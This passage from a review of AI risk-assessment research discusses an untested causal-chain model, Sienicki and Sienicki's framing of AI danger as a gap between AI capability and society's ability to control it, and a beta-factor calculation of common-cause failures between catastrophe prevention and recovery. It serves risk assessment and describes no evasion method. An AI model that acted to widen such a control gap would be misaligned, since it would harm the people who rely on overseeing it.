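Research supports many of the individual links, but it comes from fields as different as journalism, medicine and defence. Ahmed and colleagues present the whole chain as a conceptual model and leave testing it to future work. Testing the whole chain is important because it can be much rarer than any of its links. If each of four links occurred in half of all workplaces, independently of the others, the whole chain would occur in only 1 in 16. It would be more common if the links reinforce each other, as Ahmed and colleagues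 suspect. Researchers could test whether they do by following the same teams for several years.

Sienicki and Sienicki are equally careful about numbers. They describe the danger from AI as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's ability to control them, and write it as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

but they point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can actually do the subtraction. They also reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and other factors, because different paths to catastrophe depend on different things. A criminal can do great harm with a system that has almost no autonomy.

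Their most useful warning for an assessor concerns barriers that look separate but aren't. They treat preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one as two different tasks, but note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. Suppose prevention fails in 1 case out of 10, and so does recovery. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 case out of 100. If half of each one's failures have a common cause, such as the collapse of a government agency responsible for both, the beta-factor formula gives

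$$0.5 \times 0.1 + (0.5 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.0525$$

or about 1 in 19. A government doesn't have to know any of these probabilities to look for the problem. It can list what its plans for prevention and recovery each rely on, and check whether the same data centre, emergency staff or AI model appears on both lists.
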